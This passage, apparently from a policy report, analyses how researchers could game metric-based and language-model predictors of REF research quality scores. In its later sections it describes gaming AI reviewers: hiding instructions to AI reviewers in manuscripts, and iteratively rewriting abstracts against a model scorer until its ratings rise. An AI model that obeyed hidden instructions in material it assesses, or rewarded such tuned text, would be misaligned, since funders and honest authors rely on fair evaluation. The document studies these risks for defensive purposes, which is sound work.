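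Adjusting for field does not fully protect small specialisms. If the model groups beetle research with the rest of zoology, it will overestimate how often beetle experts cite other zoologists, and their citations to one another may look excessive. Treating every small cluster as a separate field would avoid this error, but a cartel might then count as its own field, in which heavy mutual citation was normal.

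Low citation rates make small fields easier to game and easier to accuse of gaming. In 2023, Clarivate left mathematics out of its annual list of highly cited researchers, saying that a small increase in citations could distort the results in a field with low citation rates. This stopped people from manipulating their way onto the mathematics list, but it also denied honest mathematicians recognition.

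The amount of gaming needed to benefit under the quality predictor may also be too small to detect. CIDRE ignores groups with 50 or fewer internal citations in a year. Ten colleagues could each arrange five citations to one article of their own and spread the 50 citations over several years. Each article would still gain as much as the little-cited one in the first example. Any method sensitive enough to detect this would probably also flag many ordinary research groups.

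### Removing, discounting and freezing citations

The simplest remedy for self-citation is to leave it out of the count. Seeber and colleagues recommend this, as do D'Antuono and Ciavarella. Abramo and colleagues object that it would penalise honest researchers, especially productive specialists. They estimate that for every extra, possibly illegitimate self-citation, it would also remove ten that researchers had been making before the Italian rules.

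Normalising the score reduces this penalty, because excluding self-citations also lowers the field average. Suppose the average fell from 1.5 to 1.35. An article with 12 citations now scores 1.71, whoever made them. With self-citations excluded, it would score 1.84 if one citation came from its authors and 1.63 if four did. An author with a typical amount of self-citation would lose little, but a specialist with good reasons to self-cite more would still be penalised.

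This loss is easier to accept if self-citations do little to help predict panel scores. A funding body could test this by training the predictor with and without them, although it would need new scores because the Wolverhampton team had to delete the old ones. If accuracy hardly changed, there would be little reason to keep an input that authors can raise so easily.

Excluding self-citations would not stop cartels, and might encourage people to trade citations instead. Seeber and colleagues therefore also suggest giving less weight to repeated citations from the same author, for example by counting the first fully, the second as a half, the third as a third, and so on. If six of an article's ten citations came from one person, those six would count as 2.45, and the article's score would fall from 1.60 to 1.34 with a field average of 1.5. A cartel could respond by recruiting more members,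 each of whom cited the article once, but that would take more effort and increase the risk that a member would reveal the arrangement.

A funding body could also use a method like CIDRE to find suspicious groups and discount their citations to one another. Automatic discounts would wrongly penalize cases like the crystallography software, so people who know the field would need to review each group. Discounting only the excess citations, rather than every citation within the group, would limit the harm from a false accusation. This approach could work against large cartels, but reviewing hundreds of small groups would take some of the time that the predictor was supposed to save.

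If a funding body counted only citations made before it announced the predictor, nobody could arrange citations in response. Including only articles published before the announcement would not be enough, because researchers can still cite old papers, as they seem to have done in Italy. The earlier count date would protect only one exercise, because researchers would then know that citations mattered and have years to arrange them before the next count.

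An early date for the count would also leave recent articles little time to attract citations. Self-citations tend to come first, so they would make up a larger share of an early count. Waiting a few years would give other researchers time to cite the work. Freezing the count several months before using it would also allow time for investigators to examine suspicious patterns.

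## Journal prestige and the choice of where to publish

Researchers have more control over where they submit an article than over its citations, which depend mostly on other people. Their choice of journal can affect the Wolverhampton predictor's output through the journal's citation rate, the journal's name and the style of the abstract.

### How the model recognises a journal

The citation rate is the most direct of the three. The team calculated it from the articles the journal published in the same year as the article being assessed, or over three years if that article was one or two years old.

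Thelwall and colleagues added journal names to their models after examining the mistakes of early versions and seeing a need to handle journals whose citation rates were a poor guide to the quality of their articles. For example, if two journals both have a citation rate of 1.3, but panels usually give 4* to articles in one and 3* to articles in the other, a model that uses the names can treat them differently. Adding names made the predictions slightly more accurate.

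A funding body could delete both inputs, but house styles would still give clues to the journal. For example, *Lancet* abstracts include funding details. In many other subjects, abstracts in the past tense tended to score lower, which may also reflect house styles. A language-model scorer given only titles and abstracts could pick up the same clues.

Even with the text removed as well, the article's own citations would still partly reflect its journal. Hudson (2024), in *Responding to incentives or gaming the system?*, cites evidence that papers attract more citations after an influential ranking upgrades their journal. More people may read the journal, or authors may cite it to suggest that their own work is of similar standing.

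Deleting only the explicit journal inputs could also change how people game the model. If the model relied on writing style instead, researchers could improve their predicted scores by copying the phrasing of a selective journal's abstracts, although any one phrase would probably have little effect. Copying phrasing is much easier than getting into the journal, but trying to get in may improve the paper.

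### How well a journal indicates quality

The case for using journals depends on how closely their citation rates are correlated with the scores of their articles. In the 2014 REF, the correlation was 0.67 in economics, 0.50 in chemistry, 0.21 in modern languages and −0.07 in art and design. The lowest correlation, −0.79 in classics, was based on only five articles. None of the negative correlations was statistically significant.

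*In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 96,031 articles from REF2021, about five times as many. The correlation was positive in all 34 Units of Assessment but never exceeded 0.5, and in four the confidence interval included zero. Among 94 narrower fields, the highest correlation was 0.54, in infectious diseases.

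The figure for economics had fallen to about 0.5. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the subject or its journals may have changed, or that the drop may be due to the different measure of citation rates. The 2014 analysis used a published indicator, which economists may consult when they judge a journal. If so, it would match their opinions better than a measure the team calculated specially.

Panel members may also have let a journal's reputation influence them, despite REF instructions to ignore it. This would make journals look like better indicators of quality than they are. How universities select articles could have the opposite effect. If a department submits articles from famous journals without much thought, but submits articles from obscure ones only after someone has read and admired them, the obscure journals will look better in the REF than they are.

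A journal's average score is also a weak predictor of the score of any one of its articles. Suppose 70% of journal A's articles are 4* and 30% are 3*, while 40% of journal B's are 4* and 60% are 3*. A's average is clearly higher, at 3.7 compared with 3.4. But if someone picks one article from each journal at random, A's article will score higher only 42% of the time. The two will tie 46% of the time, and B's will score higher the other 12%.

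Articles within real journals also received mixed scores. Among journals with more than ten articles in the REF2021 data, Thelwall and colleagues found only ten whose articles all received the same score (4* for six journals and 3* for four). No journal with more than 50 articles had the same score for over 90% of them. Famous journals sometimes publish short pieces, which may explain some of their lower scores.

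### The top economics journals

Economists often assume that an article in one of their leading journals is certain to receive 4*, and *Rising Stars* (Battistin and Ovidi, 2022) largely supports this assumption. It studied the 2,600 outputs that 28 departments submitted to the economics panel in 2014 and concluded that articles in the top journals received 4* "unambiguously".

They did not have the scores of individual articles, so they inferred them from each department's published totals. If a department submitted 20 articles in a certain journal but received only 15 scores of 4*, at least five of those articles must have scored lower. With many departments and journals, the same logic becomes a regression. In its simplest form:

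expected number of 4* outputs = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + p₃n₃

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of outputs a department submitted in the top, middle and bottom tiers of journals, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of 4* in each tier. Battistin and Ovidi assigned journals to tiers using a measure of how influential their articles are. They estimated p₁ at 89% and p₂ at 6%, and assumed that p₃ was zero. A more detailed version gave estimates for individual journals:

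| Journal | Outputs submitted | Estimated chance of 4* |
|---|---|---|
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 30 | 100% |
| *Econometrica* | 70 | 94% |
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 63 | 90% |
| *American Economic Review* | 115 | 89% |
| *Journal of the European Economic Association* | 73 | 62% |
| *Economic Journal* | 106 | 48% |
| *Journal of Public Economics* | 57 | 18% |
| *European Economic Review* | 52 | 0% (assumed) |

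Most of these figures are compatible with the REF2021 results. A journal in which 89% of articles receive 4* is a reliable guide to an article's score, but not a perfect one. The estimates for *Econometrica* and the *Review of Economic Studies* are at or slightly above 90%, a share that no large journal exceeded in 2021, but they come from a different exercise. The chance of a 4* also falls quickly below the top few journals, and is about even for the *Economic Journal*, which marks the bottom of the top tier. The correlation for the whole subject can therefore be moderate even though a 4* is nearly certain for articles in a few journals.

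Battistin and Ovidi's results also depend on their assumptions that no article in the top tier scored below 3* and none in the bottom tier scored 4*. An excellent article in a minor journal therefore could not appear in their results. The REF2021 team did not need these assumptions because it observed the scores directly.

Journal ratings also track REF scores unusually closely in economics. Hudson cites an estimate of a 0.91 correlation between economics journals' average scores in REF2021 and their ratings in the Academic Journal Guide, a list that business schools use. But the business panel's grade matched the journal's rating for only about half of 1,000 outputs submitted to it in 2014.

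Battistin and Ovidi recommend that panels save time by reading only the outputs outside the top tier. They estimate that about 86 of the 784 publications in that tier would then have received 4* although the panel had graded them 3*. An economist with a weak paper in a top journal can currently expect a good score, but a panel reader may still mark it down. The proposal would change the incentive by guaranteeing 4* to any paper such a journal accepted.

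### What happened when a list changed its ratings

The Academic Journal Guide shows how researchers respond when a journal's official status changes. The guide, published by the Chartered Association of Business Schools, rates journals from 1 to 4, like REF scores, with an extra 4* for the most prestigious. REF panels do not use it, but many business schools use it to decide whom to hire and promote because the REF never reveals the scores of individual articles. In one survey that Hudson cites, 89% of UK business academics said they used the guide.

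Hudson compared the share of papers with a UK author before and after the guide's 2015 revision, using more than 400,000 papers from 2011 to mid-2021. Researchers abroad mostly ignore the guide, so the UK share should not necessarily change if a journal simply improved or published more. Hudson also separated journals in business-school subjects from those in fields such as psychology and social science, where most authors work outside business schools and have less reason to consult the guide.

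| Journal's rating before and after 2015 | Change in UK share, business-school subjects | Change in UK share, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4 | +13% | +12% |
| 4 to 3 | +16% | −6% |
| 3 to 4 | +31% | −13% |
| 3 to 3 | +15% | −14% |
| 3 to 2 | −28% | −9% |

In business-school subjects, the UK share of papers rose twice as fast in journals that moved up from 3 to 4 as in those that stayed at 3. In journals that dropped to 2, it fell from 17.7% to 12.7%. Universities get no funding for papers that the REF itself scores 2*, so managers who treat the guide as a forecast of the REF have a strong reason to discourage staff from using these journals. In other subjects, an upgrade from 3 to 4 made almost no difference to the UK share.

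Demotion from 4 to 3 appears to have had no effect, but only seven journals were demoted this way. One of them, the *Harvard Business Review*, accounted for all of a large rise in general management. When Hudson allowed for differences between journals in a regression, the rise in the demoted group was no longer statistically significant.

These results establish that the guide influences where people publish, but aiming for better journals might improve their research. Hudson therefore looked for journals whose ratings seemed wrong. Hudson counted a promotion as unjustified if the journal's average rank on three citation measures was worse than that of every journal already in its new category. Such a journal should be easier to get into than its rating implies, so it would attract researchers who cared more about the rating than about having their work scrutinized.

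Across all subjects, the UK share of papers rose by an average of 21% in journals whose ratings did not change. In business-school subjects, it rose by a further 23 percentage points in journals with unjustified promotions and 14 points in those with justified ones. The larger rise after unjustified promotions fits the gaming explanation, but it is much weaker evidence than the overall response to upgrades. When Hudson repeated the test for all subjects with other measures of journal quality, unjustified promotions were followed by the larger rise on only four of six measures. Citation measures can also undervalue a journal that experts rightly admire. And UK academics help to compile the guide, so a journal's popularity among them might have contributed to its promotion.

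Śpiewanowski and Talavera (2021), an earlier study of economics that Hudson summarises, helps to separate the choice of journal from the choice of research. It followed working papers that UK authors had posted online before the guide's 2015 revision. These papers were less likely to end up in journals that the revision downgraded. Since at least a draft of each paper already existed, the new ratings could hardly have influenced the original research question, but they seem to have changed where the papers were published.

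A predictor that used journal names could produce the same response even without a published list. Universities would look for journals that the model seemed to overrate, and a rumour that it favoured a certain journal might be enough to attract submissions.

### Bonuses for publishing in elite journals

Many governments openly reward publication in leading journals. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compares different kinds of reward using records of submissions to *Science* from 2000 to 2009. Of the 30 countries in the study, 11 introduced a national incentive during the decade. South Korea, for example, paid a bonus of about $3,000 for a paper in a journal such as *Science* or *Nature*. In China, bonuses could be half a researcher's salary or more.

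They compared each country before and after its policy began, allowing for its spending on university research and for worldwide changes from year to year. On average, an incentive was followed by 22% more submissions. The results differed by type of reward:

| Reward | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus for the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% (not significant) |
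| Funding for the institution | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% (not significant) |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |

Cash rewards seem to have encouraged researchers to submit papers that *Science* then rejected. Career rewards were followed by a smaller increase in submissions and a larger one in publications, so they may have encouraged better work or more careful decisions about what to submit. But only two countries introduced career rewards, and other reforms may have happened at the same time. Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for causality.

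Funding for institutions is the closest equivalent to the REF. The UK introduced its system before 2000, so it could not serve as a test. The estimated 21% rise in publications is too imprecise to interpret, because the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small fall to a rise of more than 50%.

*Science* published about 800 research articles a year throughout the period, while annual submissions grew from 7,895 to 12,564. When every country tries harder to get into the same journal, most of the extra submissions must be rejected. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) describes the burden on editors and referees, who may have to assess the same paper several times as its authors try one journal after another. A predictor that rewarded elite journals would add to this work, even if it saved REF panels time.

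### Does aiming for selective journals help research?

Critics fear that rewarding researchers for where they publish changes what they study. An economist who wants to know why tenants in Swansea struggle to find housing might instead study American cities because leading journals seem more likely to publish that work. Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that journal rankings draw researchers away from local problems and the topics they prefer, and undervalue specialisms with few citations. Researchers who all aim for the same journals may also design similar studies to please the same referees.

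The predictor might add to these problems. Thelwall and colleagues looked at its mistakes and saw signs that it could underrate locally relevant research, especially if the text named a particular region. New journals would also be at a disadvantage, because they have no established citation rate and panels have scored few or none of their articles. Focus group members thought this would discourage people from sending innovative work to new journals. They said one strength of the REF is that panels can recognise excellent research in unexpected places.

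But selective journals can also make research better. Authors who expect demanding referees may design a stronger study. Thelwall and colleagues add that in some fields, journals act as gatekeepers of quality. Ignoring the journal discards the judgement of editors and referees who may know more about a narrow topic than anyone on the REF panel. This argument is stronger for a predictor that cannot assess an article's methods, because the journal is one of its few inputs that depend on experts having read the article.

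Demanding journals are worth aiming for because their referees can improve a paper, but a panel can reward that improvement without knowing where the paper appeared. If an economist adds a better comparison group to satisfy a top journal, panel members can see it in the text and should give the paper a higher score. A predictor that uses the journal's name would reward the acceptance itself, even when the referees hardly changed the paper.

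The existing studies do not settle whether the gains exceed the losses. In Hudson's data, the UK share of papers in 4*-rated journals, the most prestigious in business-school subjects, rose from 9.3% to 13.2%. This could mean that UK academics were doing better research, or that they had learned to write for those journals. Hudson did not measure what they studied, so the data cannot show whether they had abandoned local or unusual topics.

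### Journals that raise their own citation rates

Journals have their own incentive to raise their citation rates, which is to attract submissions and subscribers. An editor might press authors to cite the journal's recent articles, or publish editorials that cite many of them. Journals can also trade citations with one another, as did the groups that the Journal Citation Reports suspended from its ranking.

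The Wolverhampton team's use of logarithms protects against some of this. Suppose a journal publishes 200 articles a year, each with four citations, in a field where the average of ln(1 + citations) is 1.5. Its citation rate is 1.07. The editor then persuades contributors to add two citations of last year's articles to every new paper, which creates 400 extra citations.

| How the 400 citations fall | Average citations per article | Journal citation rate |
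|---|---|---|
| No extra citations | 4 | 1.07 |
| 20 on each of 20 articles | 6 | 1.18 |
| 2 on each of 200 articles | 6 | 1.30 |

An ordinary average, like the one behind the journal impact factor, rises equally whether an editor concentrates extra citations on a few articles or spreads them evenly. With logarithms, the editor gains about half as much by concentrating them. Spreading them still works well and is harder to notice. It also raises the citation score of every article in the journal, so all its authors benefit from both the journal's average and their own article's score without having done anything wrong.

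Using journal names as inputs offers a partial defence against inflated citation rates. If panels consistently gave low scores to articles in a journal with an inflated rate, the model could learn to predict lower scores for that journal's articles. This requires enough scored articles from the journal, and the chi-squared test must select its name as an input. A small journal, or one whose citation rate was inflated only recently, might not meet these conditions. Universities could then steer their staff towards it, much as UK business academics may have favoured journals that the guide overrated.

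### What DORA forbids

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) responds to the overuse of journal impact factors. It tells signatories not to use journal metrics "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles", or in decisions about hiring, promotion or funding. By 2024, over 21,000 people and 3,000 organisations had signed it.

Thelwall and colleagues thought that their model complied with DORA because the journal was only one input among many, their journal measure was more robust than the impact factor, and people would still score most of the articles. In their study of journal citation rates, they support DORA's advice because the correlations are never strong, but they consider the rates reasonable evidence when evaluators lack the time or expertise to read each article properly.

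Some focus group participants felt that any use of journal information went against the spirit of DORA. The REF had repeatedly told panel members to disregard impact factors, and these participants thought universities were at last moving away from them. They saw including journals in the model as a step backwards, however small the journals' influence.

The disagreement depends partly on what "surrogate" means. If a panel member reads an article and glances at a prediction, the journal is a minor piece of evidence. But suppose the model scores two articles that nobody on the panel reads, and their inputs are identical except for the journal. If one receives 4* and the other 3*, the journal alone has decided which university gets more money, even though the model also uses other inputs. The team's defence is therefore much stronger for a model that advises panels than for one that replaces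 them.

Even using a model only for advice would send assessors a mixed message about journals. Thelwall and colleagues proposed that funders adopting such a model should keep telling panel members to ignore journals, with the model as the only exception. They hoped assessors who liked impact factors would then leave those to the model, but an assessor could just as easily conclude that journals mattered after all. They recognised that the journal inputs might make DORA's message less clear, and listed those inputs among their reasons for advising against adoption.

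## Language models that grade the text instead

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have made it practical for a funding body to grade an article's text instead of using its journal, citations and author list. If the model is given only the title and abstract, adding a guest author or trading citations would no longer directly raise the predicted score. But authors write their own abstracts, and can change them more easily than any of the inputs they would replace.

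### How a language-model scorer works

A language-model scorer needs only instructions, unlike the Wolverhampton predictor, which had to learn from articles that panels had already scored. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) adapted its instructions from the REF2021 guidance for panel members, which defines the star levels and explains originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall then sent ChatGPT "Score this article:" with a title and abstract, and a program extracted the score from ChatGPT's written assessment.

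Identical requests can produce different scores, so Thelwall submitted each article five times and averaged the results. If one article receives 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 and another receives 3 every time, their averages of 3.4 and 3.0 suggest that the first is closer to 4*. A single score often reveals little. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini scored the PDFs of 58 articles 30 times each, and 95% of its answers were 3.

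The averages also tend to be higher than expert scores, so they are useful for ranking articles but not as grades. An assessor would have to convert the ranking into grades, perhaps by giving 4* to the top 40% in each subject, so an article that moved up the ranking because of its wording would move another one down.

### How well the rankings match expert scores

Thelwall tested this method on 107,212 articles from REF2021. The panels' scores for individual articles no longer existed, so he compared ChatGPT's scores with the average score of the department that had submitted each article. Every department submits work of mixed quality, so the correlations are lower than they would be with individual scores.

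| Indicator | Correlation with departmental averages, all subjects together |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.420 |
| ChatGPT 4o-mini, a cheaper version | 0.416 |
| Both versions averaged | 0.444 |
| Normalised citation score, early 2021 | 0.223 |

The correlation for ChatGPT 4o was positive in every Unit except Classics, and statistically significant in 31 of the 34. It was higher than the correlation for early citations in 26 Units, and higher than the correlation for citations counted in late 2024 in 21. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) reports that agreement is strongest in the health and physical sciences and weakest in the arts and humanities. The Wolverhampton predictor had much the same strengths and weaknesses, so using a language model to grade abstracts has not solved the problem of assessing the humanities.

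One worry about these results is that ChatGPT might have been trained on the departmental profiles that the REF publishes. Langfeldt and colleagues avoided this problem by using private ratings that staff at the University of Sheffield's Information School had given their colleagues' articles. Scores from three language models still correlated positively with the ratings, though 58 articles from one department are too few to show which model or input works best.

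### Evaluation or guesswork?

Langfeldt and colleagues found no clear improvement when language models scored the whole article instead of the abstract. The PDFs, the only input with the text, figures and references, produced one of the lowest correlations. A scorer that could judge rigour should do better with the whole article, because an abstract contains little evidence of how carefully researchers did a study. Langfeldt and colleagues concluded that the models were guessing the scores rather than evaluating the research.

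Other explanations are possible. Language models can struggle to find the relevant parts of a long document, or may mistake criticism of earlier work for a weakness in the article. An abstract may also be a good summary of claims that a journal's referees have already checked. The scorer would then be using sound information, but would still depend on authors to describe their work fairly.

The written assessments give some support to the idea of guesswork. ChatGPT criticised one abstract for leaving out details of the sample and data coding, which were in the full article. A human reviewer thought another study was useful only where it was conducted, while Gemini described it as internationally excellent. Langfeldt and colleagues ran these tests in March 2025, and later models may make better use of a full article.

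### Complex wording and claims of novelty

If a scorer relies on patterns in the text, authors may be able to imitate those patterns. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for some of them in the abstracts of 99,277 REF2021 articles. They averaged scores from three versions of ChatGPT and compared them with the length of each abstract, its words per sentence, its syllables per word and its Flesch–Kincaid grade level. The last of these estimates how many years of American schooling a reader would need:

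grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word has a grade level of 14.6. Joining its sentences until they average 30 words would raise the grade level to 18.5 without adding any research.

For 500 articles in each of the six health and life science Units, Kousha and Thelwall also had scores for individual articles. These were Thelwall's own estimates of the REF grade, so they are a weaker standard than a panel's scores. The correlations for Clinical Medicine were:

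| Feature of the abstract | Correlation with ChatGPT scores | Correlation with individual expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grade level | 0.329 | 0.124 |
| Words per sentence | 0.306 | 0.150 |
| Letters per word | 0.234 | 0.023 |
| Syllables per word | 0.220 | 0.039 |

The paper's text and tables differ on which figures are for grade level and which are for syllables per word. Two table captions appear to be swapped, because the results for all 34 Units match the text. The table above follows the text.

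More complex abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 Units, but significantly higher departmental averages in only nine. In six Units, including Education and several humanities subjects, departments with more complex abstracts had lower averages. Length was also more closely related to ChatGPT scores than to departmental averages. Longer abstracts had higher ChatGPT scores in 22 Units, including History, and lower ones in seven, including Clinical Medicine, where journals often impose strict word limits. Length was significantly related to departmental averages in only 15 Units, and in 12 of those the longer abstracts came from lower-scoring departments.

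Using departmental averages exaggerates the contrast between ChatGPT and experts. In Clinical Medicine, the correlation between words per sentence and expert scores was 0.150 for individual articles but 0.039 for departmental averages. The figure for individual articles was still about half the correlation with ChatGPT's scores.

Kousha and Thelwall did not test whether complex wording causes higher scores. For example, molecular biologists may use longer words than researchers who survey patients, and ChatGPT may score molecular biology papers higher for their topics or methods rather than their vocabulary. If so, adding long words to a survey paper would not raise its score.

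Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched abstracts for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first time" and "a novel approach". About 17% of abstracts contained at least one, and ChatGPT scored these 0.08 to 0.11 of a star higher on average than the rest, depending on the main panel. In the health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 for originality but only 0.002 for rigour. This could mean that ChatGPT accepts claims of novelty uncritically, or that researchers with original findings tend to say so.

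An experiment by M. Li and colleagues, summarised by Kousha and Thelwall, provides better evidence of causation. Language models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. Under the standard instructions, AI reviewers generally gave higher scores to the assertive versions and lower scores to the cautious ones, although the effect varied between models.

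### Do journals and topics still matter?

A journal may still influence an article's score when it is left out of the inputs. Thelwall and Kurt found in 2025 that ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles in higher-impact journals, even though it was given only their titles and abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall, in their study of style, point out that such journals may simply publish better research on average. The model might instead respond to the journals' house styles, much as the REF2021 model could. It is less likely to recognise the journals themselves, since ChatGPT could rarely identify an article's journal from its title and abstract in earlier tests.

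Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, tested whether the wording and topics of articles are linked to their scores even within a single journal. He scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals with two downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. With the OpenAI model, the word "we" appeared in 55.5% of abstracts in the higher-scoring half and 39.1% in the lower half. The association held within 11 of the 15 journals, so differences between journals cannot fully explain it. "We" was also more common in articles that REF panels scored highly, so the model may be reproducing a pattern in expert judgement.

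The models also tended to give higher scores to articles about viruses and genes, and lower scores to articles about students or using questionnaires. Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles, so he could not tell whether this was bias or a real difference in quality. But the OpenAI model gave relatively high scores to virus research and the Google model to machine learning, so at least one of them must be biased. He warns that researchers who learn of these differences might switch topics, for example by giving up survey research.

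### Experiments on rewriting papers

Most experiments on how authors can game language models concern computer science conferences, which choose among unpublished papers and have begun to try AI-generated reviews. Authors can hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a manuscript, though most conferences forbid this. Changing the visible text is harder to prohibit because authors are supposed to revise their papers.

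Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewrote only the abstract, which was about 3.5% of a typical paper. Their usual procedure was:

1. A language model writes four new versions of the abstract.
2. An AI reviewer reviews the whole paper six times with each version.
3. The version with the highest average rating replaces the current abstract, if it beats it.
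4. The process repeats until it has run five times, which takes 20 versions and 120 reviews.

They tried three kinds of rewriting. One preserved the meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's contribution. For 80 rejected conference papers, they compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the rewritten paper. The best of the three rewrites raised ratings by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of papers. Chance alone should produce this for at most 15%, since each of the three tests has a 5% chance of a false positive. The significant increases averaged 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

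Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, allowed changes to any part of a preprint except its data, equations, figures and results. Across more than 500 preprints and three AI reviewers, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and about 75% of papers gained at least one point. Changing how a paper described its relation to earlier research, or expanding its discussion, worked better than polishing sentences. Emphasising strengths was more reliable than trying to explain away weaknesses, which often made the reviews worse.

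In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found a much smaller effect. They had the open model Qwen3.6-35B review 984 papers submitted to a reviewing system for language technology research, edit each paper in response and review it again, for ten rounds. They compared several sets of editing instructions with a control in which the model repeatedly scored the unchanged paper.

| Edits allowed | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
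|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Superficial edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| No explicit ban on deeper changes | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% |

The 36% of papers that improved after superficial edits overstates the effect of the edits, because 27% rose with no edits at all. The results were stronger among papers that the conference had rejected, of which 42% rose and 19% fell. Allowing the model to invent evidence did not help much. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model tended to avoid fabricating results, or that its changes made the papers inconsistent.

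Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between these experiments' results. Li et al. and Yang et al. kept a revision only if it did better in new reviews, whereas Hatzel et al. continued from each edited version whatever its score. Repeatedly testing revisions against a scorer could therefore help an author much more than a single round of chatbot advice, which may do little.

Some of the edits may also have improved the papers, although a clearer abstract only helps readers and does not make the experiment it describes more rigorous. Hatzel and colleagues did not ask people to review the new versions. Human judgements would have been an unreliable standard anyway, since two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.26.

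### When reviewers and authors adapt to each other

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models what would happen if a whole research community adapted to superficial reviewing. In the model, authors choose between exploratory research and papers designed to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick judgements based on outward signs of quality. People or machines can do either kind of reviewing.

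In their main example, a published paper is worth 1 to its author, and a paper designed for acceptance costs 0.1 less to produce. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, while superficial reviewers do the reverse. If y is the share of superficial reviews, the advantage of designing a paper for acceptance is:

advantage = 0.1 − 0.2(1 − y) + 0.2y = 0.4y − 0.1

Authors therefore abandon exploratory research once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. They switch to papers designed to please reviewers, which take less effort to write. These papers add to reviewers' workload, which pushes more reviewers towards quick judgements. The community can settle into either careful reviewing of exploratory work or superficial reviewing of papers designed to please. Both outcomes have an acceptance rate of 65%, but if papers designed to please are worth only 0.6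 as much to science, the value of accepted work falls by 40%, which a count of publications would not show.

The model uses invented numbers, so it shows how such a trap could arise, not how likely it is. It also fits conferences better than the REF, where a department submits a fixed number of outputs for its staff. Producing papers faster would therefore not add to the panels' workload, and that part of the cycle would mostly disappear. Authors would still respond to superficial assessment, and the funding body would decide what share of articles a language model scored.

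### Published articles are a different target

A conference author can test a manuscript against a language model and revise it until the deadline. The REF assesses articles that journals have already published, so an author would have to tune the abstract before publication, perhaps years before the funding body chose a model. This makes gaming harder, but it could still work, because Li and colleagues found that abstracts tuned to one model could also raise scores from another.

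Journal referees also provide some protection. Thelwall (2025), in *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, expects authors to try writing for language models but doubts that it will achieve much, because referees may reject exaggerated claims and models keep changing. He thinks the main harm will be wasted time. The argument about referees is strong for exaggeration but weaker for a rewrite that preserves the meaning, which gives a referee nothing to object to.

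In another way, published work is more exposed, because a typical language-model scorer receives only the title and abstract. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the abstract was a tiny part of what the AI reviewers read. Under *Nature Communications*' reviewing criteria, Li and colleagues did raise the ratings of 20 papers the journal had already published. However, Kousha and Thelwall note in their study of novelty claims that it remains unclear whether wording systematically affects the scores of published articles in general.

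A university could also exploit a language-model scorer without rewriting anything, by running the same or a similar model on all its articles and submitting the highest-scoring ones. This would have been difficult with the Wolverhampton predictor, because universities did not have the scores needed to train a copy.

### The cost of rewriting

Gift authorship and most arranged citations depend on other people, but an author can rewrite an abstract without help. Li and colleagues' procedure took about five minutes and $1 for a ten-page conference paper, and scoring only the abstract should cost less. The rewritten abstract can look like ordinary editing, so authors are unlikely to be punished for it.

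In the earlier invented example, the model scored half of all articles, moving from 3* to 4* was worth £30,000, and arranging a gift author cost £300. The gift would pay for itself only if it raised the article's chance of 4* by at least two percentage points. If rewriting an abstract cost £5, including the author's time, an increase of about 0.03 percentage points would be enough, so even a method that rarely worked could be worth using on every paper.

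Rewriting an abstract takes little effort, and newcomers could do it almost as easily as well-connected professors, so it might distort the ranking less than gift authorship would. But in the experiments, some papers gained far more from rewriting than others, and readers would still have to cope with abstracts written for a machine.

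## Model designs that weaken the incentive

Some remedies for gaming, such as dividing credit among authors or discounting suspicious citations, deal with one input at a time. A funding body could also redesign the whole model by dropping the inputs that are easiest to change, giving them less weight, adding randomness to the scores, or keeping the scoring rule secret.

The Wolverhampton team tried removing inputs from a model of REF scores, but measured only the effect on accuracy, not on gaming. The evidence for giving inputs less weight comes from economic theory and a mobile phone experiment in Kenya that also tested secrecy. The case for randomness is mainly theoretical.

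### Dropping inputs

Thelwall and colleagues compared three sets of inputs. The full set of 1,000 gave the most accurate predictions in most Units, so removing the journal and text inputs would usually reduce accuracy somewhat. In Chemistry, however, the nine bibliometric inputs worked best. In Physics, those nine and the full set did equally well, and both beat the nine plus the journal citation rate. Adding a useful input should not normally make predictions worse, so the Physics result may be partly due to chance.

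A nine-input model would give chemists less reason to choose a journal for its citation rate. But it would use citations and author counts, so gift authorship and traded citations would still work. They might work better, because the model would have fewer other inputs.

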